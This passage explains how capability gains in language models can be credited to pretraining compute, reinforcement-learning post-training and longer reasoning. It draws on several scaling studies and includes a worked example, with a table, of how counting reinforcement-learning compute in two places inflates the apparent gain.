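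Reinforcement learning's share of the gains can be much smaller when a benchmark allows several attempts instead of one. When the chess models had one attempt per puzzle, reinforcement learning consistently improved their scores. When they had 16 attempts and needed only one success, reinforcement learning hardly helped the larger models, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

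Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gave seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the same reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. For each size, they fitted

log(error rate) = −k log(compute) + constant

where k measures how fast errors fall as reinforcement-learning compute increases. It was higher for larger models but rose little beyond 32 billion parameters. Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters followed the same form. The base model still mattered, since the largest Llama model peaked at about 50% on new problems and the largest Qwen model at about 59%.

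In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on the same 50 billion tokens, then ran reinforcement learning until the scores stopped improving. The larger model started and finished higher on MATH, but it gained no more from reinforcement learning than the smaller one. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics to the smaller model's pretraining raised its gain substantially.

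Tan and colleagues measured how fast the error rate falls proportionally, while Bansal and colleagues measured the final gain in percentage points. If a small model's error rate falls from 80% to 60% and a large model's falls from 40% to 25%, the small model gains more points (20 versus 15), but the large model eliminates a larger fraction of its errors (37.5% versus 25%).

The evidence that the gain grows with pretraining data is stronger than the evidence that it grows with model size. The data's content matters too, as the extra mathematical text showed. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) likewise reports that reinforcement learning results depend on how the base model and the training problems interact, as well as on total compute.

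Bansal and colleagues raised the GSM8K accuracy of a model trained on only 4 billion tokens from about 2% to 18%. But some repeat runs on such early models failed to improve, and the reported scores exclude those runs. Weak base models may therefore gain even less than these results suggest.

These gains are mainly in the skill that the researchers trained. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics improved programming only marginally and lowered the larger models' scores on logic puzzles.

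### Results from each stage of post-training

Developers usually post-train a model in several stages. They often fine-tune it on example answers, then teach it to prefer the better of two answers, and then apply reinforcement learning. Open projects publish the model from each stage, so researchers can measure what the next stage adds.

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on openly documented post-training, describes final reinforcement-learning runs on models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters that had already been through preference training. Reinforcement learning improved the smaller model's scores on MATH, GSM8K and IFEval, a test of following instructions. The team chose the final version of that model by its results on MATH and IFEval, which probably somewhat overstates the gains on those two tests. The results also measure the contribution of reinforcement learning only when it comes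 last.

*Olmo 3* (2025) covers a family of models that did not all go through the same post-training stages. Its Think models went through fine-tuning, preference training and then reinforcement learning, while its RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The three stages can be combined in eight ways, and Olmo 3 provides roughly five: no post-training, fine-tuning alone, fine-tuning with preference training, all three stages, and reinforcement learning alone. Researchers can use these to compare reinforcement learning when it comes first and when it comes last, but they would need the other three combinations to calculate a Shapley value.

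*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the developers started the family's Instruct models, which answer without long reasoning, from the fine-tuned Think model. An analyst who compared the first Instruct model with the base model would therefore credit the effects of both rounds of fine-tuning to Instruct fine-tuning alone.

### Where to count the compute

The shares of the gain credited to compute and post-training depend on where analysts count reinforcement-learning compute. Suppose an old model used 10^24 FLOP of pretraining and no reinforcement learning. A new model uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and the same amount for reinforcement learning, and performs as well as the old recipe would with 4 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining. The total gain is 40×.

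| Where reinforcement-learning compute counts | Compute | Post-training | Product | Shares on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under compute | 4× | 10× | 40× | 38% and 62% |
| Under post-training | 2× | 20× | 40× | 19% and 81% |
| Under both, wrongly | 4× | 20× | 80× | 38% and 81% |

The first row suits a forecaster who expects a chip shortage, since reinforcement learning needs chips too. The second suits someone who wants to know what the whole post-training stage added, including the compute it used. The third counts the same 2 × 10^24 FLOP twice and doubles the apparent gain.

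The size of this error depends on how much of the training compute goes to reinforcement learning. Ho and Berg thought the reasoning models they studied probably used less than 20% more training compute than their base models, so double counting would inflate the gain by a factor of less than 1.2. In the chess study, the estimated best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% of total compute for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. At 28%, the factor would be about 1.4.

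Counting only input tokens can understate the compute used in reinforcement learning, because a model may generate many attempts for each piece of text it reads. *RLP* (2025) tests a form of reinforcement learning that used 170 million input tokens but about as much compute as ordinary pretraining on 6 billion. Applying the formula C = 6ND to the input tokens alone would miss about 97% of that compute.

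Moving compute from pretraining to post-training can also give compute a negative share of the gain, because total training compute can fall while capability rises. The other inputs together then account for more than 100% of the gain. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

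Compute used to generate answers should be counted separately. In the example, suppose the new model's gain falls from 40× to 16× when its answers are kept as short as the old model's. Longer reasoning, counted last, then accounts for the remaining 2.5×. If reinforcement-learning compute is counted under compute, the 40× gain is the product of 4× from training compute, 4× from post-training and 2.5× from longer reasoning.

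The 2.5× can't be converted into a total amount of compute without knowing how much people use the model, because training happens once but every answer requires compute for reasoning. If longer reasoning took an extra 10^15 FLOP per answer, 10 billion answers would take an extra 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the new model's training compute.
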